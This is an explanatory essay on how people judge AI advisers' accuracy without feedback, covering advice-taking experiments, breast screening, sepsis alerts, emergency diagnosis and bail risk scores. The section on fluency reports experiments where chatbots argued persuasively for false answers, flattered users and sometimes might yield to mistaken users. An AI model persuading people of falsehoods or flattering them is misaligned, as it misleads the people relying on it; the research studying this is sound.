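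In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, some less accurate advisers agreed with participants more often than more accurate ones did. One adviser was right 60 per cent of the time but shared so many of the participant's errors ($s=0.25$) that the two agreed on 80 per cent of trials. Another was right 80 per cent of the time, shared few errors ($s=0.05$) and agreed on 60 per cent. Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy made no reliable difference to their ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on how far the advice moved their decisions, but agreement had a larger one. Even people who received feedback gave some extra weight to advisers who often agreed with them.

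Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of people advising one another. Without feedback, people who shared a bias came to trust one another more than they trusted outsiders. Someone who chooses among AI tools by how sensible their answers seem could likewise end up with the one that shares her biases.

An AI can also agree with its user because her opinion influences its answer. If it simply repeated her opinion, it would agree every time and be exactly as accurate as she is. Its answer can likewise influence her opinion if she reads its recommendation before making up her mind. In all of these experiments, people committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Many users of AI never do, so the agreement they remember may be very weak evidence that the AI is accurate.

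### Giving more weight to confident cases

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give more weight to agreement on cases they feel sure about, which they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Suppose the claims handler is sure about half her claims and right on 95 per cent of those, but right on only 55 per cent of the rest. If her errors and the AI's are independent, she will agree with the 90 per cent AI on 86 per cent of the claims she is sure about, and with the 60 per cent AI on 59 per cent. On the claims she is unsure about, the figures are 54 and 51 per cent, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from the claims she is sure about.

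Their third experiment tested whether people give agreement more weight when they are confident. Three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant was confident, one agreed more when the participant was unsure, and one was unaffected by confidence. Someone who only counted agreements would have trusted all three equally. Without feedback, people were influenced more by the adviser who agreed with their confident judgments than by the one unaffected by confidence. That adviser also had slightly more influence than the one who agreed with unsure judgments, but the difference could have been due to chance. With feedback, people tended to place the least trust in the adviser who agreed with their confident judgments, perhaps because it told them little they didn't already know.

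Lu and Yin found a more complicated result with AI. In their third experiment, they varied whether people agreed and disagreed with a model on cases they felt sure or unsure about. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less, but only if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about. If they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about, such disagreement made no difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own judgment may ignore a warning that should alarm them. However, the analysis covered only 308 of the 402 participants. The groups had differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin left out the people who agreed most. This made the groups' rates of agreement comparable, but the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

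Weighting by confidence works only if people are right more often when they feel sure. That was barely true of the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments. When they claimed to be at least 90 per cent confident, they were wrong 45 per cent of the time. On her most confident answers, a person with that error rate would agree 55 per cent of the time with an adviser that is always right, and 45 per cent of the time with one that is always wrong.

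### Why the experiments gave different results

Jones and colleagues also chose practice questions that made agreement useless as a sign of an adviser's accuracy. In every experiment, each participant discussed two practice questions they had originally answered correctly and two they had answered incorrectly, so an adviser that was always right agreed with them just as often as one that was always wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this could have stopped people from learning through agreement.

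The formula with shared errors covers all the experiments:

| Adviser | Person right | Adviser right | Both wrong | Agreement | Reliance without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, always right | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% switched |
| Chatbot, always wrong | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 89% switched |
| Dating model, no shared errors | 70% | 70% | 0% | 40% | Lower |
| Dating model, all errors shared | 70% | 70% | 30% | 100% | Higher |
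| Dots adviser, more accurate | 70% | 80% | 6% | 62% | Higher |
| Dots adviser, less accurate | 70% | 60% | 12% | 54% | Lower |

In each pair, people relied more on the adviser that agreed with them more often, whether or not it was more accurate. They learned about accuracy in the dots experiment because the more accurate adviser there also happened to agree with them more often. This doesn't prove that agreement was the whole reason, since the experiments differed in other ways. The dots advisers appeared about 100 times each and gave only short spoken answers, while the chatbots had four practice conversations and could argue their case.

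Repeating the chatbot experiment with questions that participants usually get right would test this explanation. If they were right nine times out of ten, the helpful adviser would agree with them on about 3.6 of the four practice questions and the unhelpful one on about 0.4. If people still followed both equally, agreement would be a poor explanation. Choosing at random from the existing 30 questions wouldn't be enough, because participants answered only about half of them correctly.

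The result without feedback is good evidence that people could not judge the adviser from what it wrote. But until somebody runs that test, we shouldn't assume that an experienced claims handler who is right about most claims would also fail to notice an AI that is always wrong.

It does seem to apply to people who use AI for questions they know little about. Jones and colleagues note that people most often consult chatbots about things they don't already know, where their own answers may be little better than guesses. An accountant who asks an AI about tax can learn something from how often they agree, but she can't if she asks it about immigration law. Agreement is therefore most informative where she needs the AI least, and she may be tempted to extend her trust to immigration law anyway. Lu and Yin's participants similarly judged a model on cases they were sure about and then followed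 it on cases they weren't.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that simply telling people how accurate a model has been can reduce the influence of agreement. It used the same 30 dates with 466 new participants. After the first 20 dates, the researchers told participants that their model had been either 50 or 80 per cent accurate. Those told 80 per cent relied on their model more, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had an overall effect.

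Earlier agreement may still have affected how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, but the effect depended on the model's stated accuracy. Among people told that their model was 80 per cent accurate, those who had agreed with it more often seemed to switch slightly less, although that difference could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves.

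That would be a reasonable thing to do. Once a user knows $b$, she can turn the agreement formula round to estimate her own accuracy:

$$a=\frac{\text{agreement}+b-1}{2b-1}$$

If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, errors are independent and she agrees with it on half the cases, then her own accuracy is $a=0.3/0.6=0.5$, no better than guessing. If she agrees with it on 80 per cent, then $a=1$. She has much more reason to defer to the AI in the first case. If the AI is right only half the time, she can't work out her own accuracy from how often they agree, and in the experiment agreement made little difference to people who had learned that their model was 50 per cent accurate.

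A single accuracy figure can also mislead. All the participants saw the same predictions for the last ten dates, but those who had learned the higher figure trusted them more. People were applying a figure that described dates they had felt sure about to dates they were unsure about.

### Fluency, explanations and stated confidence

Users without feedback can also judge an AI by how it presents its answers. In the third chatbot experiment, fluent argument in a conversation persuaded 42 per cent of students to accept a wrong answer on the last question, while a bare statement of the same answer persuaded 17 per cent.

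An explanation also gives a knowledgeable user something to check. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have influenced people. Among participants who were 90 per cent confident in their original answers, chatbots were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing for a falsehood. Among those who were 50 per cent confident, the difference was about one point. True hints given without an explanation had no such advantage over false ones. So a good explanation can help someone who already has a firm view, but a user who is unsure will find a false explanation about as convincing as a true one.

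Participants' descriptions of their expertise did not predict how well they resisted persuasion. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted it slightly better. Chatbots that flattered people were more persuasive, even after the researchers accounted for how much participants had disagreed at the start. Only an experiment that varied flattery at random could show that it was the cause.

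An adviser's stated confidence is informative if the adviser is right more often when it sounds sure. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, two advisers were always right when they said "I'm sure", and the other two said it regardless of whether they were right. Confident advice influenced people more than hesitant advice did. People who received feedback learned to give confident advice more weight when it came from the first two advisers. People without feedback showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance. An organisation should therefore check an AI's confidence scores against known answers before displaying them, because users will probably respond to the scores even if they are uninformative.

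### Consistency and agreement between models

A user can also ask an AI the same question several times. If it recommends paying a claim seven times and refusing it three times, at least three answers are wrong. But ten identical answers may all be wrong, because an AI that misreads a date format will probably misread it every time.

Suppose an AI judges 80 per cent of claims correctly every time it is asked, judges 10 per cent wrongly every time, and answers at random on the other 10 per cent. Its overall accuracy is 85 per cent. If the handler asks about each claim five times and sets aside those with conflicting answers, she will remove nearly all the claims it answers at random, and the AI will be right on about 89 per cent of the rest. This improvement is useful, but repeating the question cannot reveal the mistakes the AI makes every time.

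A model's change of mind during a conversation can be a stronger sign that its original position was false. Across the four chatbot experiments, models abandoned a false position in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they had to defend one, but abandoned a true position just once in 1,467 conversations. Users got no such warning in the other 92 per cent, and GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never gave way in 702 conversations. The researchers had also instructed the models to hold their positions. Without that instruction, a model might give way to a user who is mistaken, and a change of mind would then be a much weaker sign.

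Asking a second AI raises the same problem of shared errors as comparing an AI's answers with one's own. Suppose two AIs are each right on 80 per cent of claims. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68 per cent of claims and be right on 94 per cent of those. If they are both wrong on 15 per cent of claims, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar material, they will agree on 90 per cent but be right on only 83 per cent of those, which makes them a less useful check even though they agree more often. When two AIs disagree about whether to pay a claim, exactly one of them is wrong, so the handler knows that the claim needs a closer look, but not which recommendation to believe.

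## Medicine: late, partial and altered outcomes

Doctors may have some advantages over claims handlers in learning when an AI is right, because biopsies and blood tests settle many of their questions and hospitals keep records of what happens to patients. But the answer may come two years later, go to a different doctor or depend on treatment that the AI prompted. The table applies the five questions about learning settings to three uses of AI in medicine.

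| Question | Screening mammograms | Sepsis alerts | Emergency diagnosis with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the AI's errors follow visible cues? | Unclear | Unclear | Probably few that doctors notice |
| Does the user learn the right answer? | Yes for women she recalls, seldom for the rest | Usually, while the patient is on the ward | Seldom |
| Does it come while the same version is in use? | Yes for recalls, perhaps not for missed cancers | Usually | Only if news arrives quickly |
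| Does it come for all kinds of case? | No | Mostly, but staff may not notice the misses | No, and bad news is more likely to arrive |
| Does acting on the output change the outcome? | Hardly | Yes | Sometimes |

### Screening mammograms

In breast screening, a radiologist looks at X-rays of women who have no symptoms and decides which to recall. If she recalls a woman, more scans and perhaps a biopsy soon show whether the woman has cancer. If she does not, nobody looks again until the next screening round, unless symptoms appear first.

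A Swedish trial called MASAI shows how large these two groups are. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (The ASCO Post) reports that the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI helped radiologists find cancers and sorted the mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. The reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

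A hypothetical radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms with AI support and matches the trial's rates would recall about 110 women, 32 of whom have cancer. She can learn whether each of the 110 has cancer. Of the 4,890 women she sends home, about eight will have an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines this as a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

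By the time an interval cancer appears, the hospital may have replaced its AI and the woman may have gone to another hospital. The radiologist will hear about the cancer only if somebody traces it back to her reading of the mammogram. Even then, the cancer doesn't prove that she or the AI made a mistake. As Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains, some interval cancers went unnoticed at screening, while others are new. Someone has to re-examine the old mammogram to decide which kind it was, and a reviewer who knows that a cancer followed may see signs that nobody could reasonably have spotted at the time.

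The radiologist's feedback depends on whether she recalled the woman, whatever the AI advised. If she recalls someone whose mammogram the AI classified as normal, she soon finds out whether she or the AI was right. If she dismisses a spot the AI marked, she finds out only if a cancer turns up later. She therefore gets prompt feedback on one kind of disagreement and almost none on the other, as the auditor did with her invoices. When the AI assigns a mammogram to a single radiologist, she also has no second reader whose disagreement could alert her immediately.

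Two experiments suggest that radiologists are likely to make mistakes in the cases where they get the least feedback. In one that Sánchez describes, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without an AI's prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they typically found 71 per cent alone but only 39 per cent with the prompts. In a screening programme, they would have sent home the women whose cancers they missed.

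The other experiment gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI. It was right about the first ten mammograms, then wrong about 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The AI's perfect start gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but its later suggestions were less accurate.

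Both experiments included far more AI errors than radiologists would see in practice, and the MASAI results are more reassuring. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. Science Media Centre Spain calls this a 12 per cent reduction, but the results are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial supports the claim that AI support does not lead to many more missed cancers, but not that it leads to fewer.

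Screening is therefore a kind environment for learning about the women the radiologist recalls, but a wicked one for learning about the others. Keeping a better record of her own cases would help only a little, because if 106,000 women were too few to establish whether AI support reduces interval cancers, she cannot find out from her eight. She has to rely on results from a whole screening programme.

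### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can prevent it from getting worse. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when someone seems to be developing it. The patient is usually still on the ward a day or two later, so staff can see what happens whether or not the software alerted them. In that respect, the setting looks kinder than breast screening.

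Even so, staff at many hospitals used a poor model without recognising how poor it was. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, the model had identified 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, which is about seven false alarms for each correct one.

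Sánchez's explanation is that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's performance across a whole population. This better explains why they would overlook missed cases than why they would overlook false alarms. A nurse who responded to 50 alerts would find about six of them correct, and she would almost certainly notice that most were wrong. To notice a miss, she would have to treat a patient with sepsis and remember that no alert had come. The information needed to judge the model was available, but someone had to tally it across patients.

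Correct alerts become harder to count once staff act on them, because an alert can look false if the treatment works, as with the factory's warnings about its pumps. If this had happened to another 33 patients for every 100 with recorded sepsis, the model would have been right in 24 per cent of its alerts, not 12, and would have identified 50 per cent of cases, not 33. But it would still have missed the same 67 patients, so successful treatment could explain only part of its poor results.

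*The risks of risk assessment* (2024), on using predictions to choose treatments, cites a 2019 paper by Lenert and colleagues titled *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* When doctors act on a model's predictions and prevent the illness, the predictions can look wrong. A hospital that checks its model's accuracy every year may therefore drop a model that has been helping to prevent illness.

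*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves mathematically that the reverse can happen too. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who deteriorates than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In an invented example, a model divides 200 patients into two equal groups. Without treatment, 40 patients deteriorate in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group, which gives an AUC of 0.70. If staff treat the high-risk group and 15 deteriorate there, the AUC falls to 0.56, even though 25 fewer patients deteriorate. If the treatment is harmful and 50 deteriorate there, the AUC rises to 0.74.

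But if the hospital used to treat everyone and now uses the model to withhold treatment from low-risk patients, a falling AUC means those patients are doing worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's stated risks are accurate both before and after staff start using it, the model has not changed patients' outcomes. For example, if the model predicts that 40 per cent of the high-risk group will deteriorate, and 40 per cent still do after staff act on the prediction, treating them made no difference. These proofs cover two groups of patients in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In real sepsis care, hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so a hospital can't tell from its AUC alone whether the model is helping or harming patients.

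Predictions can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. When engineers retrain the model on recent records, the data include deaths that its predictions helped to cause.

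This example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. If some of those patients would have benefited from more treatment, their deaths would make the scores look more accurate.

Ward staff can therefore learn roughly how often alerts are false alarms, provided they allow for illnesses that treatment prevented. But the ward is a wicked environment for learning whether the alerts help patients. To find that out, the hospital needs to compare similar patients treated with and without the alerts.

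### Emergency diagnosis with a language model

Emergency physicians often see a patient only once. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, interviewed 11 clinicians and surveyed 24 physicians in two US emergency departments. Clinicians said they usually didn't learn what happened to their patients, and the news they did get was mostly bad. Some wrote down patients' phone numbers. One carried a list in a pocket but could track only a couple of patients per shift.

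Suppose, using invented figures, that a physician follows a chatbot's diagnoses for 1,000 patients and 900 of the diagnoses are correct. If she later hears about 30 of the 100 mistakes and 30 of the 900 correct diagnoses, the chatbot will seem to be right half the time. She would then trust it too little, because she heard about a larger share of its mistakes than of its correct diagnoses. If she hears about none of the outcomes, she has no reason to change how much she trusts it.

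Some patients may have no later diagnosis to compare with the first. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* followed 1,204 patients from four emergency departments. Expert raters found that 8.4 per cent later received a different diagnosis. But about a quarter of the patients went home and had no hospital stay or documented visit to a doctor afterwards, so a mistake in that group could easily have gone unnoticed. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* found that the diagnosis changed for 10.1 per cent of 515 patients admitted to a Swiss hospital's internal medicine wards.

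When a patient does stay in hospital, somebody there knows the final diagnosis but may not pass it on. *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* found that doctors who take over a patient seldom report back to the previous doctor. People who hand patients over do seem to want this feedback. In a German survey of ambulance staff, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 95.4 per cent said they would use an official way to learn the hospital's diagnosis if they had one.

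Doctors in this position have to judge a chatbot's advice mostly by reading it. Experiments suggest that they reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work on complex written cases and gave a randomly chosen group of them access to GPT-4, now an old model. That group scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

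Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but that claim seems to be out of date. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, itself a randomised study, describes a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also mentions signs that the benefits are larger when physicians are trained in AI or work in a way designed for collaborating with it.

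Bad advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six invented cases. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the chatbot's suggestions on three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

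*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals, reports that correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved alone. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold.) The professionals often followed the AI but could not reliably tell when they should. Telling them to trust it less would have protected them from some bad advice but also led them to reject some good advice.

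Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Telling doctors which AI answers to doubt may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones, which those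 models might share. The trial also didn't test whether doctors could spot errors after the traffic lights were removed.

Some evidence from real consultations suggests that doctors don't simply copy an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who did and didn't receive a chatbot's assessment, and a classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying. It makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the comparison could miss doctors repeating the chatbot's rare mistakes, since these would barely change the average note. The notes also can't show whether doctors ignored good advice.

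On this evidence, emergency diagnosis is a wicked environment for learning when to trust a chatbot. Physicians seldom find out the correct diagnosis, the cases they do hear about are disproportionately those that went badly, and they can't make up for this by judging how convincing the chatbot's advice seems.

### When the right answer is an expert's opinion

In all three settings, someone, often another doctor, has to decide what counts as the right answer. Experts graded the physicians' reasoning in the GPT-4 trial, so the model's score of 92 per cent reflects how well its answers satisfied them on six written cases, not how patients would have fared.

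Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied managers at a major US hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. All five had scored highly against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them in practice. When the managers looked for reasons, they began to see how uncertain the experts' labels were.

Uncertain labels make it hard to know how accurate an AI is. Suppose experts have labelled a set of X-rays as normal or abnormal and are right about 90 per cent of them, and an AI agrees with 95 per cent of their labels. The AI's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85 per cent, if the experts were right every time it disagreed with them, to 95 per cent, if they were wrong every time. A radiologist who compares the AI with these labels can't tell where in that range it falls, and she may count it as mistaken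 in cases where it was right and the experts were wrong.

*Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* reports similar doubts among emergency clinicians who received feedback on their diagnoses. One said that even a clear X-ray would probably not have changed the treatment of a patient with the right risk factors, because it doesn't necessarily rule out pneumonia. This feedback is useful for showing a doctor that someone disagrees, but it may not show who is right.

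A label can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Sánchez describes a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Anyone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found them accurate. But hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the proportion of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

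In breast screening, a biopsy can confirm that the AI found a cancer, but not that the cancer would ever have harmed the woman. The MASAI trial did not measure how many harmless cancers doctors found, or how many women died of breast cancer. A hospital that says its AI was right should therefore specify whether it judged this by a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a panel of experts.

### Whether doctors improve with practice

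Medical experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, such suggestions misled the most experienced readers less than the others, probably because they had better judgments of their own to compare with the AI's. But they had gained that experience by reading mammograms, not by using AI, and they still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

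Long use of an AI may even weaken the skills a doctor needs to check it. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the drop. If it did, these doctors had become less able to notice what the AI missed.

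None of these experiments followed doctors through months of using an AI to see whether they got better at accepting its correct advice and rejecting the rest. The nearest evidence that feedback would help comes from a study without AI. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays with differing feedback, then ten more with none. Among interns who had no feedback on the first 20, confidence explained 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the last ten. The figure was 12 per cent for those who learned whether each diagnosis was right and 19 for those who also learned why.

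The interns' environment was kind because they got a prompt answer for every X-ray, but their confidence was still a weak guide to their accuracy. Twenty cases are also very few. The researchers could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own accuracy or had improved in some other way, such as at diagnosis.

Parts of ordinary medicine come close to these conditions. When an AI marks a possible growth during a bowel examination, the doctor can look at the spot immediately. If she removes the growth, a laboratory can identify it. She can learn a good deal this way about the AI's false alarms, but not about growths that she and the AI both miss.

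A blood test that every patient has anyway would make an even kinder learning environment. For example, an AI might estimate the potassium in a patient's blood from a heart tracing, in a hospital that measures everyone's potassium within the hour. If nurses take the blood before anyone acts on the estimate, doctors can promptly compare the estimate with a measurement that treatment hasn't altered. They could learn within weeks how far to trust the AI and for which patients, provided the hospital kept testing everyone and not just those with abnormal estimates.

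## Courts and company strategy: outcomes that are never seen

A hospital can measure every patient's potassium, whatever an AI has estimated, but a court that detains a defendant before trial can't find out what he would have done if released. Similarly, lawyers and executives who take an AI's advice see how a lawsuit or an investment turned out, but not how it would have turned out if they had acted differently. The best evidence on such decisions comes from bail, where courts keep records of tens of thousands of similar cases.

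### What a bail judge can learn

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, calculated from details such as the defendant's age and previous arrests. It predicts whether he will miss a court date or be arrested again, outcomes that researchers call pretrial misconduct. If the judge releases him, court records will show whether he did either, but if she detains him, he has no chance to do so.

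Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It is a severe form of selective feedback. If the score wrongly rates a man as dangerous and the judge follows it, no later event will reveal the mistake, whereas a new arrest may reveal that the score wrongly rated a man as safe.

The records also depend on whether defendants can afford bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge often sets an amount of bail, and the defendant goes home only if he can pay it. Two men with the same risk score and the same bail can leave different records because only one of them has savings. Developers build risk scores from these records, so they can't see the outcomes that are hidden from judges either.

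Even when courts record an outcome, the judge who made the decision may not learn of it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where a defendant rearrested while on release generally came before a different judge, so the judge who released him could easily never hear about the new arrest.

### How researchers compare judges with an algorithm

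Detained defendants may differ from released ones in ways that are missing from the records, and Angelova and colleagues show how little can be learned from the raw data. When they assumed first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the risk score ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

Researchers can work around this problem in many courts because cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar mixes of defendants, and some judges release many more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in release rates in a method called contraction.

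In this invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit misconduct. The stricter judge releases 80, of whom 16 do. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the ten with the highest risk scores and counts the misconduct among the remaining 80. If seven of the ten had committed misconduct, 11 cases remain, compared with the stricter judge's 16. At the same release rate, detaining people by score would have prevented five more cases than the stricter judge's decisions did.

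This comparison makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it should, because the lenient judge had already detained ten people she thought dangerous. It also doesn't show whether the algorithm would have released any of those ten, or how they would have behaved if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also studied whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite it as influential evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone.

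Another method fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that any defendant several judges would consistently detain would have committed misconduct if released. This is reasonable if judges make different mistakes, but if they all distrust the same harmless kind of defendant, the method treats their shared mistake as correct.

The trial that *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* proposes, in which chance decides which cases come with an AI's recommendation, needs fewer assumptions. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains what a court could establish with one. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants:

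| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 820 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 120 | 115 |
| Released and did not | 680 | 705 |

Because the court formed the groups at random, about the same number of people in each would have behaved well if released. With the AI, judges released 25 more such people, so they made about 25 fewer unnecessary detentions. This estimate doesn't require knowing which detentions were unnecessary.

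The trial can't show exactly what would happen if the AI decided alone. If the AI would have released 60 people whom the judges detained, anywhere from none to all of them might have committed misconduct if released. D'Amour shows that the uncertainty about the AI grows in proportion to the size of this group.

### Whether judges improve on the score

Angelova and colleagues studied a city where judges could override the score's recommendation. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations overall. They detained 12 per cent of the people recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention.

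To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100 per cent, and so estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released the same proportion of people but chosen them strictly by score.

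About 90 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by following the score while releasing the same share of defendants. On average, their choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The last figure is the least certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all. The finding that most judges did worse than the score is much firmer. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Local law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is harder to defend their overrides as serving some other purpose.

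Angelova and colleagues add that the court could have released everyone and had a lower rate of misconduct. They estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent among the defendants who were actually released. The estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the two rates may be equal. Releasing everyone would also have led to more cases of misconduct, about 15 for every 100 people arrested. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, which gives about 13 cases per 100.

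Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a lower figure from a different study, in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't contradict the 90 per cent, because his figure is a minimum and measures something else.

The remaining tenth of judges did better than the score. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the score's inputs. The difference seems to come from information the score didn't use. Weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with signs that did predict it, such as a perceived threat to others. In a survey, stronger judges gave more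 weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

So there do seem to be valid cues that the score is wrong, and a few judges use them. The 90 per cent estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the skilled share could be close to zero or above 20 per cent.

### Whether judges learn

If ordinary experience taught judges when to override, longer-serving judges should do better. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between judges' performance and their years of experience, though with only 62 judges they could have missed a modest one. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, and no other background predicted performance.

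The researchers also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After allowing for chance, judges' performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, so those who did badly at first usually continued to do badly. The correlation would be just as high if all the judges had improved by the same amount, so it doesn't prove that nobody learned. But weaker judges evidently didn't catch up with stronger ones.

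Judges did respond to one kind of feedback, which came when they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually another judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions had no detectable effect on the rate of misconduct among the people released, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

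A judge can see a vivid case like this only after a defendant is released. She never learns which detained defendants would have gone home, kept their jobs and returned for trial. If she learns mainly from the disasters she hears about, she will come to distrust release recommendations more than they deserve.

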